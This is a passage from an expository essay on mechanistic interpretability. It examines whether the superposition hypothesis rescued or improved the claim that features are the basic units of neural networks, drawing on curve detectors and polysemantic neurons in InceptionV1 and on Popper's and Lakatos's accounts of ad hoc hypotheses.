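# Superposition and the claim that features are the units of neural networks

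## Features as units, and the neurons that did not fit

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers in the field usually describe networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge or a floppy ear in a photograph. In 2020 a group at OpenAI proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, much as cells are the basic units of living things. But the group also reported that many of the neurons they wanted to read as features responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is now the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Whether this hypothesis improved the original claim or only protected it from refutation depends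 partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as a good repair to a theory.

### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what any particular neuron should respond to.

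For one input, the outputs of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers, the activation vector. For a layer of 500 neurons, this vector can represent a point in a space with 500 dimensions, one for each neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the neurons. How far an input lies along a direction is the sum of each neuron's output multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero.

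Two neurons, A and B, are enough to show a direction that is not a neuron. Suppose a layer encodes curves along the direction 0.6A + 0.8B and fur along the direction 0.8A − 0.6B, and compare two photographs:

| Photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | Curve direction | Fur direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, no fur | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Curve and fur | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The curve reading is 5 both without fur (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) and with it (0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1). Someone watching the neurons one at a time would see both respond to the curve, then A rise and B fall when fur appears, and would struggle to say what either neuron is for. The two properties are completely separate in this layer, but they don't line up with the neurons.

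### The claims of 2020

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened a series of articles on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group of people could hope to go through them one by one. (A "neuron" here means a detector that the network runs at every position in the image.) The series was called Circuits because its contributors wanted to study circuits, which are sets of features together with the weights that connect them.

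In the first of the essay's three claims, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" and that they "correspond to directions," which a note defined as linear combinations of neurons in a layer. They added that researchers can study and understand these features rigorously. The other two claims build on this one. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

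Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and modeled them on the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that it is worth stating a strong version of what you believe, even if some of it turns out false.

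Olah and colleagues also offered the claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. This makes the first claim, that features are the units of neural networks, harder to assess, because a defender faced with evidence that it is false could retreat to saying that it is still a useful way to look at networks. To their credit, Olah and colleagues wanted the claims tested empirically. They wanted interpretability to work like a natural science, and argued that statements about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited.

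### The best case: curve detectors

Researchers in 2020 disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features at all. Nearly everyone accepted edge detectors in the first layers. Many doubted that neurons further in really detect ears, cars or faces, and suspected that they pick up textures or other patterns that merely go along with those objects. Olah and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into a case in between, a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of roughly 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, worked through much of the evidence at length. There are seven arguments:

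- *Feature visualization.* Adjust the pixels of an image, step by step, to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and a curve appears. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the neuron's output, so the link is causal.
- *Dataset examples.* The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at its preferred angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or misaligned ones.
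- *Synthetic examples.* Artificial curves work too, across many backgrounds and degrees of curvature. Some simple drawings pushed activations to 24 standard deviations above average. Straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect.
- *Joint tuning.* Rotate a photograph that excites one curve detector and its response fades while that of the next detector in the family rises.
- *Implementation.* The incoming weights amount to a readable method for finding curves. Cruder curve detectors in the previous layer excite the neuron when they lie along the tangent of its curve, and inhibit it when they face the opposite way.
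- *Use.* The later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things with curves in them.
- *Handwritten circuits.* The researchers set all the weights by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, published this reconstruction.

The hand-built version is probably the most persuasive evidence on the list, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working detector. The direct measurements are weaker evidence. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly neuron 3b:379 had responded to them. Strong activations went with curves. But most activations are weak, and when the researchers weighted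 each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent. They attributed the rest to noise and to labelling errors, since many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves on closer inspection. That explanation is plausible, but it is a judgement about one neuron by the people who proposed the hypothesis. They conceded in *Zoom In* that their arguments could not rule out that the neuron also responds to some rare second stimulus.

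The measurements in *Curve Detectors* also show two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations the curve detectors cover, although *Zoom In* describes them as covering every orientation. "Double curve" neurons in the same layer partly explain the gaps, because they respond to curves at two quite different angles and help to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied this layer with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active items in a large learned list of directions. Some of the directions it learned respond to curves at angles for which the layer has no neuron. Gorton presented these as examples from a very early study and did not attempt a systematic survey. Still, some curve features seem not to correspond to individual neurons, even in the layer used to showcase meaningful neurons.

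### Two claims under one name

The literature often conflates two claims. The *neuron claim* is that each neuron in a network encodes one feature. The *direction claim* is that a network's activations are built from features, each encoded as a direction that need not be a neuron. The neuron claim is stronger. It implies the direction claim, because every neuron is a direction, but the layer with the curve and the fur satisfies only the direction claim.

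Before 2020 few people had reason to distinguish features from neurons. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) said in a footnote that they used "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. They traced the search for the image that most activates a neuron back to neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel had found a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at certain angles. Someone who follows that model asks what each artificial neuron is for and expects one answer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) later described this as a convenient ideal, in which each neuron of an image classifier would fire only for a particular visual feature, such as the color red.

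Olah and colleagues formally defined features as directions, but their evidence that features are the units of neural networks came from neurons. The three features they examined closely are all single neurons or families of neurons: the curve detectors, a family that responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and a neuron that detects dog heads in any pose. More generally, they cited thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, from which they concluded that neurons, "or in some cases, other directions", are typically understandable. Their glossary describes features as directions "and often simply individual neurons". The essay works through only one example of a feature that is not a neuron, in its later discussion of circuits, where the network spreads a car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, though the idea was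 some years older.

The evidence from 2020 was about particular neurons. It also supported the claim that features are directions, but only because a meaningful neuron is a meaningful direction. It gave little reason to expect that other directions would make sense where the neurons did not.

Earlier work had looked at other directions, with mixed results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reported that adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gives a direction that responds most strongly to black and white mosaics. They also found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons. An older study by Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, while a later one by Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons more meaningful. If neurons are more interpretable than random directions,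 something about them is special and it made sense to start with them, but it doesn't follow that every neuron is worth studying.

### Cats, cars and neuron 4e:55

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, or 4e:55 for short, responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. *Zoom In* presents it as the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. (A neuron with a single meaning is monosemantic.)

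Neuron 4e:55 had been a known puzzle since 2017, when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images for each neuron, requiring every image to excite it strongly and penalising images that resembled one another. One neuron's images showed various kinds of ball, a mostly coherent idea, but those for 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. They concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) called such neurons "poly-semantic" and suggested rotating to a different set of axes to separate the meanings. They also said they had chosen this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons they had not worked out, so the main evidence for the claim about neurons came from a favourable case.

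A neuron is anomalous when it responds to things that have nothing relevant in common, which is surprisingly hard to show. A neuron can respond to things that look different and still detect one kind of thing. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron, for example, fires for heads facing left and heads facing right. The network handles the two orientations in separate, mutually inhibiting pathways and then joins them, and the result is still a dog-head detector.

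Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found a neuron that was hard to interpret in a variant of AlexNet, an older image classifier. For each neuron they studied, they took the 1,000 images that activated it most strongly, sorted them into ten clusters, and started a separate visualization from the average image of each cluster. The puzzling neuron, in a late layer, fired for turtles, scuba divers and sharks, which suggested "something underwater", but it also fired for bells, human faces and trucks. Wherever the optimization started, it tended to end at something like a turtle in goggles. The neuron may have responded to a mixture of concepts, or been one part of a code spread over many neurons. Or it may have detected a round outline, somewhat like goggles, that most of these images shared. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods for tracing which pixels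 were responsible, but neither showed which explanation was right.

Olah and colleagues were more confident about neuron 4e:55. Its visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and they saw no subtle element common to all three. This is a decent argument, since a shared element strong enough to drive the neuron should appear in images optimized to activate it, but it assumes that people would recognize the element when they saw it.

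Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, credits the 2016 paper with first observing polysemantic neurons in deep networks and Olah's 2018 work with first stressing how much trouble they would cause. Neuroscientists already called the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity, and had observed it perhaps as early as 1998. Sharkey finds it curious that mechanistic interpretability, which borrowed so much from neuroscience, had not borrowed this idea, and he treats polysemantic neurons as the anomaly that ended the field's first phase.

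### Twenty-five connections in one weight

The problem with neurons that have several meanings is easiest to see in circuits. If a neuron that detects wheels feeds a neuron that detects cars through a large positive weight, the weight means that wheels count as evidence for cars. But if each neuron has five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, and Olah and colleagues pointed out that nobody can consider those individually. Some of the connections may be useful, and others may be side effects that the rest of the network has to cancel out, but an analyst can't tell which are which from a single number. If the chain includes a third neuron with five meanings, there are 125 routes through two weights.

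A polysemantic neuron makes every connection it takes part in hard to interpret, including its connections to perfectly clear neurons, whereas an uninterpretable neuron would only leave a gap in our understanding of the network. Olah and colleagues therefore called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the whole agenda. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with pure features, or to train networks that would not develop such neurons.

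### Language models looked worse

Neurons were harder to interpret in networks that process text than in InceptionV1, which classifies images. The best-known count of how many can be explained comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which covered all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, received passages of text with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. The explanation captured more than about half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. Just over 1,000 neurons reached a score of 0.8, and OpenAI remarked that most of these were not very interesting.

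This figure dates from 2023, and it mixes several causes. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so some of the failures came from the explainer. OpenAI also noted that a badly explained neuron might be highly polysemantic or might track a single concept for which humans have no word, and the score does not distinguish these cases. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made some improvement by no longer requiring a single description per neuron. It sorts a neuron's activations into groups by meaning, then describes each group and revises the description against the neuron's actual behavior. The resulting explanations match activations significantly better than explanations written in a single pass. That improves on the 2023 method but does not support the claim that neurons are the units of the network, because the gain comes from allowing a neuron to have several meanings.

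The well-explained neurons may also fit their explanations less well than their scores suggest. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested GPT-4's most confident explanations by checking whether each neuron fires on all and only the texts that involve the stated concept, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even these explanations had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

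### What the anomaly contradicts

If 4e:55 is what it appears to be, the neuron claim is false as a claim about every neuron. Few people held it in that form, and *Curve Detectors* states outright that not every neuron is meaningful. Olah and colleagues believed that the *typical* neuron is understandable, which a single cat-and-car neuron, or even a dozen, cannot refute. Testing that claim requires knowing how common such neurons are. *Zoom In* gives no frequencies for InceptionV1, beyond remarking that networks often contain polysemantic neurons. For GPT-2, the 2023 count is evidence against the typical-case claim, even after a generous allowance for GPT-4's failings as an explainer.

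The direction claim survives, because it never required any given neuron to be a feature, and the curve-and-fur layer shows how two clean directions can produce two muddled neurons. A critic might object that the essay's vocabulary makes the claim too easy to defend. Its glossary defines a feature as any scalar function of the input (later authors have defined the term differently). By that definition 4e:55 is itself a feature, though a "polysemantic" rather than a "pure" one, and no neuron could count against the statement that features are the units of networks. The statement has content only because the same glossary entry adds that features are typically *meaningful*, meaning that they respond to a property of the input that can be put into words. That assertion is doubtful for neurons, and in 2020 it had barely been tested for directions.

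Moving from neurons to directions also makes the claim harder to test. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and anyone can pick one and check it. A layer has infinitely many directions, so if one of them makes no sense, a defender can always answer that it was the wrong one. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist. In 2020 Olah and colleagues made the existence of such directions their first claim, but they still had no general procedure for finding the ones that a neuron like 4e:55 should split into.

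## When an added hypothesis improves a theory and when it only shields it

When researchers find a meaningless direction, a defender of the direction claim can reply that it is the wrong direction. Whether that reply is legitimate depends on when scientists may protect a claim from evidence that seems to contradict it. Philosophers of science have argued about this for more than a century, mostly with physics in mind, and their standards apply fairly well to neural networks.

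### A failed prediction refutes a bundle

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a physical theory alone. An astronomer can't predict where a planet will be tonight from Newton's laws alone. The astronomer also needs auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions that connect the theory to observations, such as the masses and positions of the other planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out the logic. If the theory and the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, we will observe some result O. We don't observe O. So at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from this argument alone.

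Imre Lakatos, in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), gave an example of how a theory can be defended against a failed prediction. Suppose that threads break when loaded beyond their strength, that this thread can bear one pound, and that someone hangs two pounds on it. The thread holds. Perhaps a magnet in the ceiling pulled the weight up, damp made the thread stronger, the scales were wrong, or the laboratory assistants lied. Or perhaps it was not a thread but a "superthread", and superthreads never break. This last explanation only changes the meaning of a word, and that kind of change deserves particular suspicion in a field where researchers still disagree about what a feature is.

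The case against the neuron claim also depends on the auxiliary hypothesis that the cats and cars that excite neuron 4e:55 have nothing relevant in common.

Philosophers call the general point the Duhem–Quine thesis, and Lakatos separated a weak reading of it from a strong one. The weak reading, which is hard to dispute, is that no experiment can single out one assumption as false. The strong reading is that there is also no rational way to choose among the possible repairs. If so, asking whether superposition was a good repair would be pointless. Karl Popper and Lakatos both rejected the strong reading, and each proposed a rule for choosing.

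### Popper's rule

Popper agreed that a defender can always reconcile a theory with the facts by adding hypotheses. In work first published in 1934, he proposed accepting an added hypothesis only if it makes the whole theoretical system more testable than before. He considered an addition ad hoc if it merely removes the contradiction, and called such moves "conventionalist stratagems".

He tightened the rule over the next three decades. In the 1950s he required that the new hypothesis be testable independently of the anomaly that prompted it. By 1963 he also wanted some of those tests to succeed. He held throughout that scientists should say beforehand which observations would make them give up the theory.

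Lakatos thought this was too strict in one respect. Every theory has unexplained exceptions, and scientists who dropped a theory whenever they found one would never learn what it could do.

### Lakatos's hard core and protective belt

Lakatos judged series of theories, which he called research programmes, instead of single theories. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that they may change or replace. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that when a prediction fails, supporters blame the belt and never the core. The *positive heuristic* is a rough plan for developing the belt. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt included astronomers' assumptions about the number of planets.

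Lakatos put a condition on changes to the belt that makes this a standard rather than dogmatism. A change is *theoretically progressive* if the new version predicts some fact that nobody expected from the old one, and *empirically progressive* if somebody then finds such a fact. A programme is progressive if its changes are both, and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos required new predictions at every step but confirmation only occasionally, because the necessary instruments or mathematics may take years to arrive.

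For Lakatos, a new fact must be improbable, or even impossible, in the light of earlier knowledge. A second white swan is therefore not a new fact to someone who already knows that one swan is white. By this standard, finding another neuron that responds to both cats and cars would add little support to the superposition hypothesis, since researchers proposed the hypothesis to explain neurons of that kind.

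### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet further out was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where that planet had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, searched that part of the sky and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of the predicted position.

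Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century on modern figures (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier again kept the theory and proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan. An amateur reported seeing it cross the face of the Sun, and two experienced observers reported sightings during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm any of them. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for Mercury's extra motion without an additional planet.

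The same astronomer had twice proposed a new planet to protect the same core. Both proposals could be tested, so both changes were theoretically progressive. Nobody in 1860 could have accepted one and rejected the other based on the form of the argument, and if anything, the success with Neptune was a reason to expect that Vulcan existed. The difference became clear only when later searches failed to find Vulcan.

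Even then, astronomers kept Newton's theory despite failing to find Vulcan. Lakatos counted 85 years between when they accepted Mercury's motion as an anomaly and when they accepted it as a refutation. Counting from Le Verrier's announcement in 1859 to Einstein's calculation still gives 56 years.

Lakatos also invented a planetary case. A planet strays from its path, so a physicist proposes that a second planet is disturbing it. Telescopes don't show the second planet, so the physicist proposes that a cloud of dust hides it. A satellite doesn't detect the cloud, so the physicist proposes that a magnetic field upset the instruments. Lakatos first told this story to show that Newton's theory might not rule out any observation. Some thirty pages later he used the same series of proposals as a model of steady progress, but added that each prediction was eventually verified.

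A reference article on his work, *Lakatos, Imre (1922–1974)*, contrasts Neptune with a worse repair than Vulcan. The Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse reconciled fossils with the biblical creation by supposing that God had made the rocks with fossils already in them. No independent test could bear on this. Gosse and Vulcan illustrate two of the three meanings that Lakatos gave to "ad hoc", and his own example of the remaining one is a formula that Max Planck published in 1900:

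| What is wrong with the added hypothesis | Example |
|---|---|
| It predicts nothing new | Gosse's ready-made fossils |
| It predicts something new, but none of it turns up | Vulcan |
| It may predict new facts correctly, but it is a patch that does not grow out of the programme's own plan | Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies |

Planck's formula became the starting point of quantum theory, so a patch can turn out to be very important.

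### When to give up

Lakatos held that evidence overthrows a theory only when a rival explains what the old theory got right, also predicts new facts, and proves correct about some of them. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 radio talk, he said that "there is no refutation without a better theory." He also asked for leniency towards young research programmes, which may need decades to produce confirmed predictions.

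It is less clear that he thought scientists must always wait for a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he seems to have thought people could reasonably abandon Marxism with nothing to replace it. He also wrote in the 1970 essay that scientists might have to abandon a programme's hard core once the programme stops anticipating new facts.

Paul Feyerabend objects, in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, that the standard sets no time limit. A programme that looks degenerate today may be about to begin a long advance, so without a deadline there is never a point at which its supporters must give it up. If a deadline were set, they could ask why, having been allowed to wait that long, they should not wait a little longer.

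One of Lakatos's own cases supports Feyerabend. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Several measured weights were not, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. Half a century later, physicists realised that chemically pure samples can be mixtures of atoms with different weights, which chemical methods cannot separate, and Prout's idea became part of the modern theory of the atom. The parallel with neurons that mix several features does not show that the superposition hypothesis is right, because Vulcan's supporters could have drawn a similar parallel.

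Feyerabend seems to be right that Lakatos has no rule for when to quit. Lakatos more or less conceded this in the 1973 talk, where he said that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round, as long as its record is kept public. We can still use his method to judge how well a programme is doing at a given date. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima, 2025) does this for a current dispute in physics over whether hidden causes dating back to the Big Bang could fix even the settings that experimenters choose for their instruments. Kitajima concludes that the more usual view *currently* does better, and defends judging unfinished theories this way on the grounds that Lakatos did the same with Prout's. A verdict on superposition also has to be given as of a particular date.

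### Explanations that are hard to vary

Lakatos's test takes time to apply. The physicist David Deutsch proposed judging the explanation itself, by whether its details could be changed while it still accounted for the same facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. You could put other gods in the story and still predict the same seasons. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. If you remove the tilt, the explanation no longer predicts seasons.

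Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned this into a formula for mechanistic interpretability. They score an explanation E by

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is a measure of how complex E is. E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, meaning that no small edit to it would raise the score. An edit that improves the fit has to improve it by more than it adds in complexity.

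The formula has two limitations. Swapping Demeter for another goddess changes neither the fit nor the complexity, so there may be no small edit that improves the myth's score. The definition therefore excludes the myth only if every edit must make the score worse, rather than just fail to improve it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not specify this. Acc(E) also covers only data that the explanation was built to fit, so the score cannot replace Lakatos's requirement that a theory predict new facts.

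Still, the idea identifies a weakness in the Vulcan hypothesis that was visible early on. A heavy planet near the Sun, a lighter one further out, or a swarm of small bodies would each have produced Mercury's extra motion. The superposition hypothesis is similarly flexible. A neuron with three meanings contradicts the neuron claim, but the superposition hypothesis by itself does not fix how many features a layer holds or how much their directions overlap, so an analyst could choose both to suit almost any mixture of meanings. This flexibility counts against the hypothesis unless a theory or a measurement fixes those quantities.

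Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a measure of ad hocness, based on work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Let H be a hypothesis that someone adds to a theory E to explain awkward data, and let B be background knowledge. The measure is P(H) − P(H | E, B), or how much less likely H becomes given the theory and the background. They describe an ad hoc hypothesis as one for which neither the theory nor the background provides evidence. Under their formula, though, a hypothesis scores zero if the theory and background don't change its probability, and only one they make less likely gets a positive score. The verbal description is more useful here. The Neptune hypothesis does well by that description, because William Herschel's discovery of Uranus in 1781 had already shown that there could be planets nobody had noticed.

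### What was the core?

To apply Lakatos's vocabulary to neural networks, we have to decide which claim was the hard core. The two candidates give superposition opposite roles.

**If the core was the neuron claim:**

1. The programme's hard core was that each neuron encodes one feature.
2. Neurons such as 4e:55 respond to several unrelated things, so they do not encode one feature.
3. The superposition hypothesis explains these neurons by placing features along overlapping directions that need not be neurons.
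4. Anyone who adopts the hypothesis therefore gives up the hard core.
5. So superposition conceded the defeat of the neuron claim, and a new programme began.

**If the core was the direction claim:**

1. The programme's hard core was that activations are built from features, each encoded as a direction.
2. An auxiliary hypothesis held that these directions usually coincide with single neurons.
3. Together, the two implied that a typical neuron has one meaning.
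4. Many neurons turned out to have several.
5. Researchers kept the core and replaced the auxiliary hypothesis with superposition.
6. So superposition protected the direction claim.

Texts that equate "neuron" with "feature", or that rest their case on neurons, would be evidence that the neuron claim is the core, and there are plenty of them. Researchers before 2020 used the words interchangeably, and nearly all the evidence in *Zoom In* concerned neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say roughly that early work suggested individual neurons encode visual attributes, later evidence called that simple mapping into question, and researchers responded with superposition.

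The claim that features are directions looks more like the core of the theory if researchers adopted it before polysemantic neurons forced them to, and kept it afterwards. They defined features this way in 2020, in the same essay that described superposition, and some of them had suggested looking beyond single neurons years earlier. So nobody added superposition later to rescue the claim. A sceptic might reply that a claim published with a ready explanation for contrary evidence was never at much risk of being refuted.

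Later statements are a better fit for the claim that features are directions, though they also allow a weaker claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that features are generally not neurons but unseen entities that researchers have to posit and discover, like subatomic particles. In a note, they decline to commit even to the view that features are directions. Williams and colleagues likewise describe the field's core working assumption as being that features are the fundamental components of networks, without specifying how networks encode them. This assumption would also survive if the direction claim failed. But these texts date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of which claims researchers would have refused to give up in 2020.

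On balance, researchers wrote definitions that match the direction claim but spent their time in a way that matches the neuron claim. The question of which claim was the hard core in 2020 may have no answer, since Lakatos remarked that a hard core forms slowly, by trial and error.

Superposition can be judged without settling whether it replaced a defeated core claim or protected a surviving one. Lakatos thought it made little difference whether scientists call an anomaly a refutation or an exception, as long as they treat it as a real problem. Moving from neurons to directions, by itself, only makes the theory claim less. In either case, superposition improves the theory only if it makes up for that loss with correct predictions of its own.

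### Four questions for the evidence

1. **Did the hypothesis have independent grounds?** These would be reasons to expect superposition that do not come from polysemantic neurons, for instance from mathematics or from research on brains. They carry more weight if they were available before anyone needed the hypothesis.
2. **Did it predict something new?** The prediction has to concern something other than neurons with several meanings, and it should be something that people who had never heard of superposition would not have expected.
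3. **Did anyone find it?** One clear success is worth more than many cases that fit loosely. It also matters where researchers found it, because a result in a small artificial network may not hold in a large language model.
4. **Could any result have counted against it?** Lakatos would let researchers shield the direction claim, but on his account an auxiliary hypothesis such as superposition is supposed to take the tests. Interpretability researchers have set themselves the same requirement: Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of a mechanistic explanation. An answer would name a measurement that could have come out differently, and say what its supporters would have had to give up if it had.

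## What the superposition hypothesis says

Olah and colleagues illustrated superposition in 2020 with an example from InceptionV1. One neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, although it could have had a car detector there too.

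The network had already separated out cars before it mixed them with dogs. This is decent evidence against one explanation of polysemantic neurons, that a network mixes cars with dogs because it never managed to separate them. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixing frees neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they don't appear together.

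The example doesn't establish that saving neurons is the reason, and *Zoom In* says only that this is "presumably" why it happens. Olah and colleagues didn't measure how much car signal each dog neuron carries, how well a later layer recovers it, or how many features the layer holds in total. The total matters most, because a layer can mix features without holding more of them than it has neurons. In the two-neuron layer that encoded curves and fur, both neurons responded to both properties, but the layer held only two features, and their directions did not overlap.

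### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave the hypothesis its standard form in 2022. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. The hypothesis is that superposition occurs in real networks and explains why so many of their neurons are polysemantic.

In a space with m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles (orthogonal) to one another. If a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active. The overlaps can be small, though, because the number of directions that fit with every pair *almost* orthogonal grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

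Small errors still add up when many features are active at once, so the hypothesis also requires sparsity, meaning that most features are inactive on most inputs. A detector for floppy ears or for mentions of Martin Luther King is presumably inactive most of the time. The network also needs a nonlinearity to remove the remaining interference, because weighted sums can't. One such nonlinearity is ReLU, which turns a neuron's negative sums into zero. Before applying it, the network adds a constant called the bias. If the bias is slightly negative, weak false signals fall below zero and are removed, while strong real ones get through.

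Superposition can also be tested algebraically, using a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between every pair of features, and the layer is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which happens when at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others. The test only works for features that the layer represents, because a feature with no direction (a column of zeros) also leaves WᵀW without an inverse. By this test, overlap alone is not superposition. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane overlap, but a linear calculation can separate them perfectly.

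### Where the idea came from

Most of these ideas predate the puzzle about neuron 4e:55. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field modelled natural images as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary, a method called sparse coding. Neuroscientists usually think of neurons as a sparse code for the input. Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use the method in reverse, since the superposition hypothesis implies that a sparse code is hidden behind the neurons.

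Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that grew rapidly from the mid-2000s, is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of weighted sums of those numbers. This is impossible in general, but often possible if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero.

Work on mixed selectivity in brains is a closer precedent for polysemantic neurons than for superposition, because every neuron in a population can respond to every input without the population encoding more features than it has dimensions.

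The closest precursor to the superposition hypothesis is work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses may be a superposition of the vectors for those senses. They extended this idea by describing embeddings as combinations of a few items from a large set of "atoms of discourse". Gabriel Goh, who later contributed to *Zoom In*, explored the same idea in 2016 for other kinds of embedding.

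In the first version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues traced the hypothesis to polysemantic neurons. In the revised version, they credit Arora's group with the earliest reference they know of and treat the work on neurons as a parallel development. So there were independent reasons to expect superposition, some from well before 2020, though they were mostly reasons to think it possible and useful. Compressed sensing relies on powerful general-purpose algorithms to recover the original list, but a network layer has only a weighted sum and a nonlinearity. It was still an open question whether a network could make do with those operations and whether training would lead it to do so.

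### A network small enough to check

If networks can't store more features than they have neurons, Elhage and colleagues wrote, the hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed." To find out, they trained very small networks to squeeze a list of n features through a layer with only m dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the activation vector of the narrow layer, and x′ is the attempt to rebuild x. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to feature i. The same matrix, turned on its side, reads the features back out, and b is the list of biases. Each feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the loss

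L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²
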